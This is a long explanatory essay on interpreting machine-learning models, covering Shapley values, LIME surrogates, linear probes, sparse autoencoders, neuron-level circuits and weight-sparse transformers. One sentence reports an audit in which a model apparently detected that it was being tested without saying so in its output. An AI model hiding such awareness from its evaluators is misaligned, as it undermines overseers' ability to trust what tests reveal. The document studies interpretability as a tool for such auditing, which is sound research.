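*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction by a sum with one term per input. The paper's method, SHAP, uses Shapley values for the terms. To find the value for "not", we add "not" and "bad" in both orders and average the changes that "not" makes. Adding "not" first lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding it after "bad" raises it from 0.1 to 0.7, so its value is the average of −0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.25. For "bad", the average of −0.4 and 0.3 is −0.05. Adding both values to 0.5 gives exactly 0.7, the probability with both words present.

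With d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing a prediction among the inputs that has three properties. The terms add up to the model's output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the division is unique only after we choose v, which means deciding what to assume about the inputs we don't know.

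Shapley values can depend heavily on how we fill in unknown inputs. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both inputs average 0, and both are 1 in the case we want to explain. If we fill in an unknown input with its average, x₁ gets a Shapley value of 1 and x₂ gets 0. If we instead infer the unknown input from the known one, each gets 0.5, even though x₂ has a weight of zero.

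### The linear case

For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula becomes very simple. Let the score be b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Before we know input i, we expect it to contribute wᵢ times its mean. Once we know it, it contributes wᵢxᵢ. Because the inputs are independent, learning one tells us nothing about the others, and because they do not interact, the change is the same whichever inputs we already know. Every term in the average is therefore equal, and

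φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ).

Recall the lender that approves a loan if 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ ≥ 30, where the inputs are years in the job, savings and income, both in thousands of pounds. Suppose the average applicant has five years, £4,000 and £18,000, which gives a score of 40. An applicant with three years, £1,000 and £20,000 scores 29 and is refused. The Shapley values are 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 for the job, 3 × (1 − 4) = −9 for savings and 1 × (20 − 18) = 2 for income. They add up to −11, the gap between 40 and 29. (These values divide the score. Dividing the yes-or-no answer takes a different calculation, because an input then matters only when it tips the score over the threshold.)

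The example with three inputs gave three numbers, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the output of such methods in general as a list with one number for each input. For Levin's perceptron with ten thousand inputs, SHAP would return ten thousand numbers. A reader could get each of them from the weights and averages with one subtraction and one multiplication. There are as many Shapley values as weights, so if the weights were too many to grasp, the Shapley values will be too.

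### Saliency maps and exact linear maps

A saliency map colours each pixel of a picture by how quickly the network's output changes as that pixel changes. These rates are the weights of the linear model that best matches the network for very small changes to the picture. For a linear unit, the rates are the unit's own weights, so they are the same for every picture. For a network of rectified linear units, the linear model is exact within one linear region, but the rates can change abruptly at the region's edge. A picture with 784 pixels has 784 rates, and people can interpret them only if the rates form a recognisable shape.

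For a given input, a linear function can reproduce even a large language model's output almost exactly. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructed such functions for versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 by fixing parts of the calculation at their values for that input. The typical error was about a millionth of the spread of the output's values.

The resulting linear map is too large for anyone to read. In a model with a width of 4,096, a map from one word's 4,096 numbers to the output's 4,096 numbers has almost 16.8 million weights, and each new sentence needs a different map. Although the map has no nonlinear steps and almost no error, it is at least as hard to understand as Levin's perceptron.

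### What a top-ten list leaves out

The software usually shows only the largest few contributions. Suppose 100 inputs each add 1 point to a score of 100. A top-ten list then covers only 10 points, and the choice of which ten to show is arbitrary, as with the majority vote, because the inputs contribute equally. If instead the largest contribution is 50 points and each one after it is half the size of the one before, the top ten cover 99.9 per cent of the score.

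A short list of the largest contributions can even be misleading. If 90 inputs add 1 point each and ten subtract 3 points each, the total is 60, but the ten contributions largest in size are all negative. Burrell objected that top-ten lists for spam are incomplete, but a reader given only this list would expect the opposite result.

How well a short list of inputs predicts other cases depends on how the inputs vary together. Suppose the 100 contributions vary independently, by equal amounts, and the threshold is in the middle. A linear model using only ten inputs has an R² of 0.10 and agrees with the full unit on about 60 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Reaching 90 per cent agreement takes about 90 inputs. But if every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, the same ten inputs give an R² of 0.92 and agree with the full unit on 91 per cent of cases. They still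 make up only a tenth of the sum, but they predict well because they carry information about the other 90.

Some models' predictions depend mostly on a few inputs. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME by removing the inputs they ranked highest. For one model built from many decision trees, removing the top three changed the predictions about as much as removing the top 82, but for a neural network, removing more inputs did make a difference.

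LIME trades off faithfulness against brevity. It looks for the linear model with the smallest error near the case being explained, using at most K non-zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could vary with what the reader can handle, but they kept it constant, at ten in most of their experiments, so the explanation is equally long whether ten inputs matter or a thousand.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. Simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description. An explanation that matched the model on every input would itself describe the model, so it could not be much simpler than the model's shortest description. But the explanation may be wrong on only one input in a billion, so the theorem does not establish how much accuracy a useful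 explanation must lose.

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues more broadly that explanations must lose more detail as the number of parameters rises, because people can take in only so much information and an explanation cannot grow along with the model. This does not follow if the extra parameters are redundant. The linear network's 1,785,000 weights, for example, reduce to 784 without any loss. Reducing those 784 to ten does lose detail, unless the weights follow a pattern that people can use.

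### How faithful linear surrogates are

Recent measurements of faithfulness vary widely. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) trained small networks on three tasks and fitted one linear surrogate to each whole network. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) trained six language models to score pupils' writing and tried to reproduce the scores from 61 readable features, such as sentence length and vocabulary variety. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) fitted LIME surrogates to four commercial language models that classified texts.

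| Source | Surrogate | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Eshbaugh | Linear, medical insurance costs | 0.92 |
| Eshbaugh | Linear, house prices, middle incomes | about 0.65 |
| Eshbaugh | Linear, house prices, lowest incomes | 0.29 |
| Eshbaugh | Linear, the curve x·sin x | about 0 |
| Hemenway and Wolfe | Linear, six averages of related features | 0.33–0.57 |
| Hemenway and Wolfe | Linear, up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
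| Hemenway and Wolfe | 100 decision trees, all 61 features | 0.81–0.95 |
| Chen and colleagues | LIME, single words | 0.14–0.46 |

The linear approximation does worst on a network with a single input, whose output follows the curve x·sin x. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and captures none of its shape. Yet the network's behaviour is easy to understand from a graph. Nonlinearity alone can therefore make a linear approximation fail completely.

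The essay scores show that a more faithful approximation can be longer. The short linear summaries missed between 14 and 74 per cent of the variation, even though Hemenway and Wolfe tested them on the same essays they had used to fit them, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. The trees did much better on new essays. But a person cannot read 100 trees of up to ten levels, so Hemenway and Wolfe used SHAP to explain them, which adds a second approximation to the first. They did not try a linear model with all 61 features, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from combining the features and how much from leaving out interactions.

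The low figures for language models need careful interpretation, because when a model is almost certain of its answer, small changes to the text hardly affect its output, leaving little variation for a surrogate to reproduce. Chen and colleagues found this with their own method, which prompts the language model for its reasons, varies the importance of each reason and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities. R² was higher, at 0.22 to 0.59, where the language model was less certain. They also chose five combined reasons over the full list of 50, using a standard measure that penalises extra weights, but a linear model with 50 weights could hardly have done well with only about 50 trials per text.

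Among other things, a linear surrogate misses interactions between inputs. In the "not bad" example, a reader cannot tell from 0.25 and −0.05 that "not" reverses the effect of "bad". According to *SPEX* (2025), methods that give one number per input work for large numbers of inputs but cannot capture interactions, while a general method for measuring interactions works for only about 20 inputs. *SPEX* handles more inputs by assuming that only a few of the possible interactions matter.

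### Zerilli's defence of incomplete explanations

Zerilli argues that an imperfect explanation is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified. The explanation must be brief enough to understand and must predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, but it does not have to be complete or describe the steps the system really takes. We already judge people's decisions this way. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members, and scans of the members' brains would not help them. Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more of a neural network that does a person's job.

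His main example is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After the students saw the image patches that LIME highlighted as important to the predictions, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The patches were enough to justify rejecting the classifier, although they were far from a full account of it.

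Short lists also helped people without any training. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that labelled texts as Christian or atheist. The first scored higher on the standard test, 94.0 per cent against 88.6, but lower on a new collection of websites, 57.3 per cent against 69.0. The first relied on accidents of the training data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. Most participants picked the better classifier after seeing a list of at most six words for each of a few documents.

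Both successes involved a few conspicuous causes. Zerilli concedes that methods like LIME will probably fall short when many inputs contribute equally, because a short list may not predict reliably and a full list is no longer easy to understand. A wide linear unit with no dominant or patterned weights is just such a case. His standard may also be too easy to meet. In the example with 100 independent inputs, a ten-input summary agrees with the unit on only 60 per cent of applicants, which is still clearly better than chance. Zerilli adds that explanations of machines should predict at least as well as the reasons people give for their own decisions, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how well people's reasons predict.

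He also says that two variables, age and number of previous convictions, can predict the output of a 137-variable tool used in American courts to predict reoffending. The study he relies on, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, instead found that those two variables predict reoffending about as accurately as the tool does. This does not show that they explain the tool's scores, because two equally accurate predictors can still disagree about many individual prisoners.

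Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours models that people can read directly, objects that an explanation without perfect fidelity must be wrong about some cases. Zerilli replies that simplification alone does not make an explanation misleading. He considers an explanation that cites race as the reason for a high risk score when the model uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. He calls this misleading to some degree, but still valuable if it predicts the scores, because it reveals a real pattern in them. It would tell a civil rights lawyer something important, though it would mislead a prisoner who wanted to know which entry in the file to dispute.

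Rudin's objection is strongest when the person affected cannot tell whether the explanation fits their case. Eshbaugh's surrogate for house prices had an R² of about 0.65 for districts with middle incomes, but only 0.29 for the poorest tenth, which the network had not seen in training. Someone who knew only the first figure would trust the explanation too much in the poorest districts. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate its own faithfulness near each case and show people the estimate, which would warn them about a poor explanation but not improve it.

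### Is a linear model transparent?

The claim that replacing a network with a linear model makes it transparent is most plausible for cases like Eshbaugh's insurance network, which has few inputs, all with obvious meanings, and a linear surrogate with an R² of 0.92. Even there, the 8 per cent of variance in the network's output that the surrogate misses may be important. The network predicted real costs better than a linear model trained directly on the data, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.78, so its advantage must lie in what a linear model cannot represent. The surrogate leaves that advantage out, and anyone who doesn't need it could use a linear model in the first place. Hemenway and Wolfe observe that when the surrogate's R² is low, its weights describe the surrogate better than they describe the network.

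A second claim is that linear models are interpretable by design. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* notes that such models need no separate explanation, which reduces the risk of misdescribing them. Lundberg and Lee similarly write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. This is a real advantage, because anyone with the weights can calculate every input's exact contribution to the score, which no surrogate for a network can guarantee.

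Knowing each input's exact contribution does not necessarily make the score understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues, who chose linear models for their explanations, agree with Lipton that people cannot understand a linear model when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute significantly. They would need a shorter summary, as they do for a network, and it would also omit most of the score. But with a linear model, whoever writes the summary can calculate exactly how much it omits, and can tell a refused applicant that the ten reasons listed account for only a tenth of the score.

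## Reading the units and directions inside a neural network

A surrogate imitates a network's answers without describing the calculation that produces them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that calculation directly, by working out what a network's internal parts do and how they affect one another. They face Levin's problem with every unit, because a unit in a modern language model has thousands of inputs. Those inputs are also harder to understand than words or pixels, since they are the results of earlier calculations that the model learned in training.

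### One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a language model with about eight billion parameters, which anyone can download and inspect. Like most language models, it is a transformer. It divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of 4,096 numbers. The list passes through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a group of units called an MLP then processes each token's list separately. Each step adds its result to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers a network computes as it runs are called activations.

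Each MLP has 14,336 units, or neurons, for a total of 458,752 in the whole model. A neuron computes two weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers, applies a function similar to a rectified linear unit to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other sum. This takes 8,192 input weights, so at ten seconds per weight a person would need almost 23 hours to work out the neuron's output for one token. The multiplication also makes the inputs interact, so even a single neuron is more complicated than Levin's perceptron.

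Looking up these weights might show that the 2,071st number has a weight of 0.03, but not what that number means. In Burrell's spam filter, each input corresponded to a word. Here, each input is a total to which every earlier layer may have contributed, and in the last layer those contributions can come from 444,416 other neurons. The neuron therefore has many inputs, like the wide perceptron, and those inputs mean nothing to a reader, like the two inputs for the compressed pictures.

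### Olah's argument for separate parts

Olah (2022) argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that any method for understanding neural networks must overcome the "curse of dimensionality". The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by checking what it does everywhere. Olah adds that checking only realistic inputs would not avoid this problem. They fill a small part of the space, but even that part must have a great many dimensions, because almost any object could enter a photograph from any side.

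Programmers who reverse-engineer software face the same difficulty. A program may accept far more inputs than anyone could test, but its code is finite, and someone who understands the code doesn't need to test every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of what it does. But each parameter describes how one activation affects another, so it means little unless you know what the activations represent, just as y = x + 5 means little unless you know what x and y are.

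The activations form a long list, which brings back the curse of dimensionality. Olah again takes the solution from software. A hundred bytes of computer memory can be in about 10^241 different states, but if a programmer discovers that the bytes hold 25 separate numbers, such as a price and a date, the programmer has only 25 things to learn. Olah concludes that to understand a network, people must split its activations into parts that they can understand independently.

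On this view, high dimensionality is an obstacle only until someone finds the right parts. Olah's requirement is close to Lipton's decomposability, which may not be enough, since Burrell's filter was decomposable and its decisions still had no short explanation. Olah does not promise short explanations, however, and expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large computer program.

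### More features than dimensions

Neurons are the obvious candidates for these parts. Some have a single recognisable function, but others seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) revisits this example.

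*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposes that a network may represent each feature, such as "this is a cat", by a direction in the space of activations instead of by a single neuron. The network can then store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, states the strong form of the hypothesis, in which a network has far more features than dimensions.

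Suppose a network has to represent three features, A, B and C, with two neurons. It can use three directions that are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. When a feature is present, the network adds that feature's direction to the activations. We can detect a feature by using its direction as the weights of a linear threshold unit.

| Features present | Activations | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
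|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, a threshold of 0.75 identifies it correctly. If A and B are both present, each scores only 0.5 and the threshold misses both. If all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together. It also makes both neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron's value rises with A and falls with B or C.

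Interference is much weaker in a space with many dimensions, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64. If 100 features are active at a strength of 1, they typically shift the score of an inactive feature by √100/64, or about 0.16, which is easy to tell from an active feature's score of about 1. If 4,096 features were active, the typical shift would be 1, and the scores would not reliably separate active features from inactive ones. This geometry makes the spaces hard to picture, but it also lets a network store many more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once.

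Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one adding (1, 1) to the activations and the other adding (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but adding the neurons' values recovers one feature and subtracting them recovers the other. A reader then needs only a different pair of directions, whereas superposition requires more directions than there are neurons.

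### Linear probes

Researchers who already know which feature they want can look for its direction with a linear probe. For example, they might run a language model on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews and record one layer's 4,096 activations at the end of each review. They then fit a linear model to predict from these activations whether a review is positive or negative, and test it on new reviews. The probe is a linear threshold unit with d = 4,096, trained on activations instead of words.

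Researchers learn what a probe detects by finding the texts that score highest and lowest. They can't learn this by looking at its 4,096 weights, because the inputs have no names and no positions that would let researchers display the weights as a picture. If the texts include sarcastic reviews, foreign-language reviews and restaurant reviews, they can check whether the probe follows sentiment in general or something narrower, such as the word "great".

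A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations. Suppose there are three activations, (2, 1, −1), and the probe's weights are (0.6, 0, −0.8), so the score is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the weights from the activations gives (0.8, 1, 0.6), which scores 0. The researchers then run the remaining layers on the altered activations. If the model no longer describes the review as positive, that is evidence that it relied on this direction. If its description stays the same, it may use another direction, or none.

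The best direction for detecting a feature may differ from the direction along which the network represents it. In Haufe and colleagues' example, one of the two inputs served only to cancel noise, so changing both would have altered the noise as well as the signal. The difference between the average activations for positive and negative reviews may therefore be a better direction for an intervention than the probe's weights.

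A label such as "positive sentiment" is a chunk in Halford's sense, so it hides why the direction's 4,096 numbers represent positive sentiment. The label may also be wrong for texts nobody has tried.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate whole lists of activations into text without choosing a feature to look for in advance. One copy of a language model is trained to describe the activations, and another is trained to reconstruct them from the description. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes detected that it was being tested when its output did not mention this. People get a short text, but they have to trust two more networks that started as copies of the first. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and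 does not directly reward faithful explanations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a much longer list in which nearly every number is 0. Each entry in the new list, called a latent, has its own weighted sum of the activations and stays at 0 unless the sum is high enough. The autoencoder also gives each latent a direction and tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. If x stands for the activations, x̂ for the rebuilt version and z₁, z₂ and so on for the latents, a common training method minimises

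‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first part measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active latents. Raising λ makes fewer latents active but worsens the reconstruction. In the example with three features and two neurons, a perfect autoencoder would turn (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), so a reader sees at once that only A is present.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, which also has lists of 4,096 activations. Each autoencoder had 131,072 latents for one layer and was set to keep between 80 and 320 active on average. A reader would therefore have a list 32 times as long, but with at most 8 per cent as many non-zero numbers.

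If such a list is easier to understand, the number of dimensions alone cannot explain why activations are opaque. Having few latents active at once helps, provided each one means something. But computing each latent still takes a wide weighted sum with its own 4,096 input weights, which adds up to more than 500 million weights for the layer. Researchers label each latent by the texts that activate it, as with a probe, rather than by reading these weights.

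Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features by creating artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four standard designs reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features (one recovered 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four mostly missed the rare features.

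Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed random or close to random. On a test of how well people or programs can describe the latents, these versions scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. On a test that edits facts by changing latents, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. The usual tests therefore cannot establish that an autoencoder has found a network's own features, although these results do not prove that it has failed to.

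One of the comparisons is also less random than it sounds, because its autoencoders could still learn a good deal. Each direction could turn until its cosine with its random starting point fell to 0.8. Turning a random direction that far towards a given feature raises its cosine with that feature from almost 0 to about 0.6.

Even a sparse list can be long when it covers a whole network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used autoencoders on all 26 layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 425,984 latents in total, compared with 239,616 neurons in the model's MLPs. Switching the input from one version of an example to another changed between 10,700 and 31,100 latents, all of which could have contributed to the new answer. That is at most about 7 per cent of the latents, but far more than anyone could read.

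### Are the neurons readable after all?

Several researchers argued in 2026 that people had given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B continues phrases such as "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept those that contributed most, and set the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them nearly destroyed it; autoencoder latents did no better than neurons.

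Some earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders because they used an MLP's output, which mixes all its neurons. Using the neurons' own values instead made the circuits (the connected parts that perform a particular task) about 100 times smaller. However, the subject–verb task is simple, and each of the 200 neurons still has 8,192 input weights.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. A neuron's positive and negative values can play different roles, so Cammarata treats them as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable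 by the project's most generous measure.

On this account, many jobs that seem unrelated have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the threshold for counting a job as single.

How readable a neuron seems also depends on whether researchers look at what activates it or at what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that increases the chance of the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Its triggers have nothing else in common, and an automatically written description of them did not mention John, but its effect is easy to state. Neurons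 contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

These findings may be compatible with superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the 14,336 neurons in each layer pass their results on through only 4,096 numbers. Neurons could then have clear functions even if no single number in their input did.

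A network's calculation can still be large when its individual neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models by switching off the weakest neurons on each token until the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9 per cent. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times higher because the largest model has so many more neurons.

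### Weight-sparse transformers

Sparse autoencoders leave the network unchanged and describe it with a longer list of features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the network so that each unit has only a few inputs. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

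They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. At the same level of task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well.

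The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough that a person can follow every weight. The nodes include neurons and the channels through which the network's components exchange information. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to an opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

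Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction about the whole model is much better evidence for their explanation of the circuit than a diagram would be.

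The experiment also helps to separate the number of inputs from the number of parameters. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model but kept the number of non-zero parameters the same, each neuron had fewer non-zero inputs, the model predicted code better, and its circuits became smaller. This supports Levin's emphasis on inputs over Søgaard's on parameters, if circuit size is a good measure of how hard a network is to understand.

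Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and do not expect the method to produce competitive language models. They also began linking sparse models to existing dense ones. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

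### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with short English stories and, like Gao and colleagues, usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. But the search could also find circuits for tasks the model had never learned. In one nonsensical task, the correct answer was "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes answered correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

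Even for a sensible task, the search sometimes found simple circuits that matched the examples but misdescribed how the model worked. Drori used sentences in which two people had different genders, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first person. A circuit could succeed by looking at the first name, or by looking at the second and choosing the opposite. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

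Drori blames the method used to find circuits, not the training of sparse models. The search in these tests also set the unused parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but that these would have had about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each weight matters, without choosing tasks beforehand. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short computer-readable conditions for those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". Restoring the weight only where the condition held had to recover at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect,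 and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25 per cent. The condition also had to meet both thresholds reliably on new text.

| Model | Share of weights set to zero | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Python code | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori, stories, sparse | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori, stories, dense | none required | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, general text | none required | 0.4% |

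The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they have the same design. It suggests that cutting connections makes the remaining weights easier to describe. In the code model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero inputs. Some of its weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. A person can read through nine inputs, but not through the 8,192 weights of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B.

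Even so, about 85 per cent of the code model's non-zero weights failed the test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the conditions could not express, because the conditions could refer only to nearby tokens, not meaning. A description that passes shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the calculation.

### What fewer inputs leave unexplained

Naming the parts of a network can reveal how many connections link them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace its 1,024 neurons with 4,096 more readable features, then calculated how strongly every token, position and feature affects every other part. This produced about 331 million "virtual" weights. Each of the 4,096 possible next tokens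 receives almost 30,000 of them, three times the number of inputs to Levin's perceptron.

Many of these weights exist only because the features share a residual stream with 256 dimensions. In the example with three features in two dimensions, a unit that detects A receives −0.5 whenever B is present, even if B is irrelevant to its task. Turner and colleagues found the same effect in their trained model. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the next token promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Treating the largest weights as the most important would therefore be misleading.

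Turner and colleagues then removed the virtual weights that had the least effect on the model's output. The loss was about 3.3 at the end of training, and removing 70 per cent of these weights raised it by only 0.01. Removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1 but still left about 50 million weights, far more than the original model had. Roughly half of the weights they sampled improved the model's predictions on average. They suspect that a better set of features would give a shorter description, but no one has found such a set yet.

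A network can have readable parts in every layer and still combine them across layers in ways that are hard to follow. Arora and colleagues found that Llama first computes which state a city is in and then uses the state to find that state's capital. A description that linked each city directly to the capital would give the same answers but omit the intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of error in a toy model with a known structure. A popular method for finding features across several layers replaced chains of steps with sums of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but not its calculation. Making the description sparser does not prevent such errors and may encourage them, because a description that skips steps can be sparser than an accurate one.

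Some features may also have no name. Olah notes that defining a feature as a property people can put into words excludes any feature they do not understand, and suggests defining features as the independent units of a network's representation instead. Under that definition, a network could divide neatly into parts that people still do not understand. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Such a model would stay opaque even if each of its units had only nine inputs.

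The number of parts is the most predictable of the remaining obstacles. A person who spent one minute on each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, working 40 hours a week, would need more than three and a half years to get through them all. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted, and those circuits performed some of the simplest tasks a programmer could think of. Language models can write descriptions much faster, but someone still has to find out which are wrong, as with the neuron for "John".

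Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to understand whole networks in this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey's reasons include the urgent need to monitor current models and investigate their misbehaviour, so the change does not show that breaking networks down completely is impossible.
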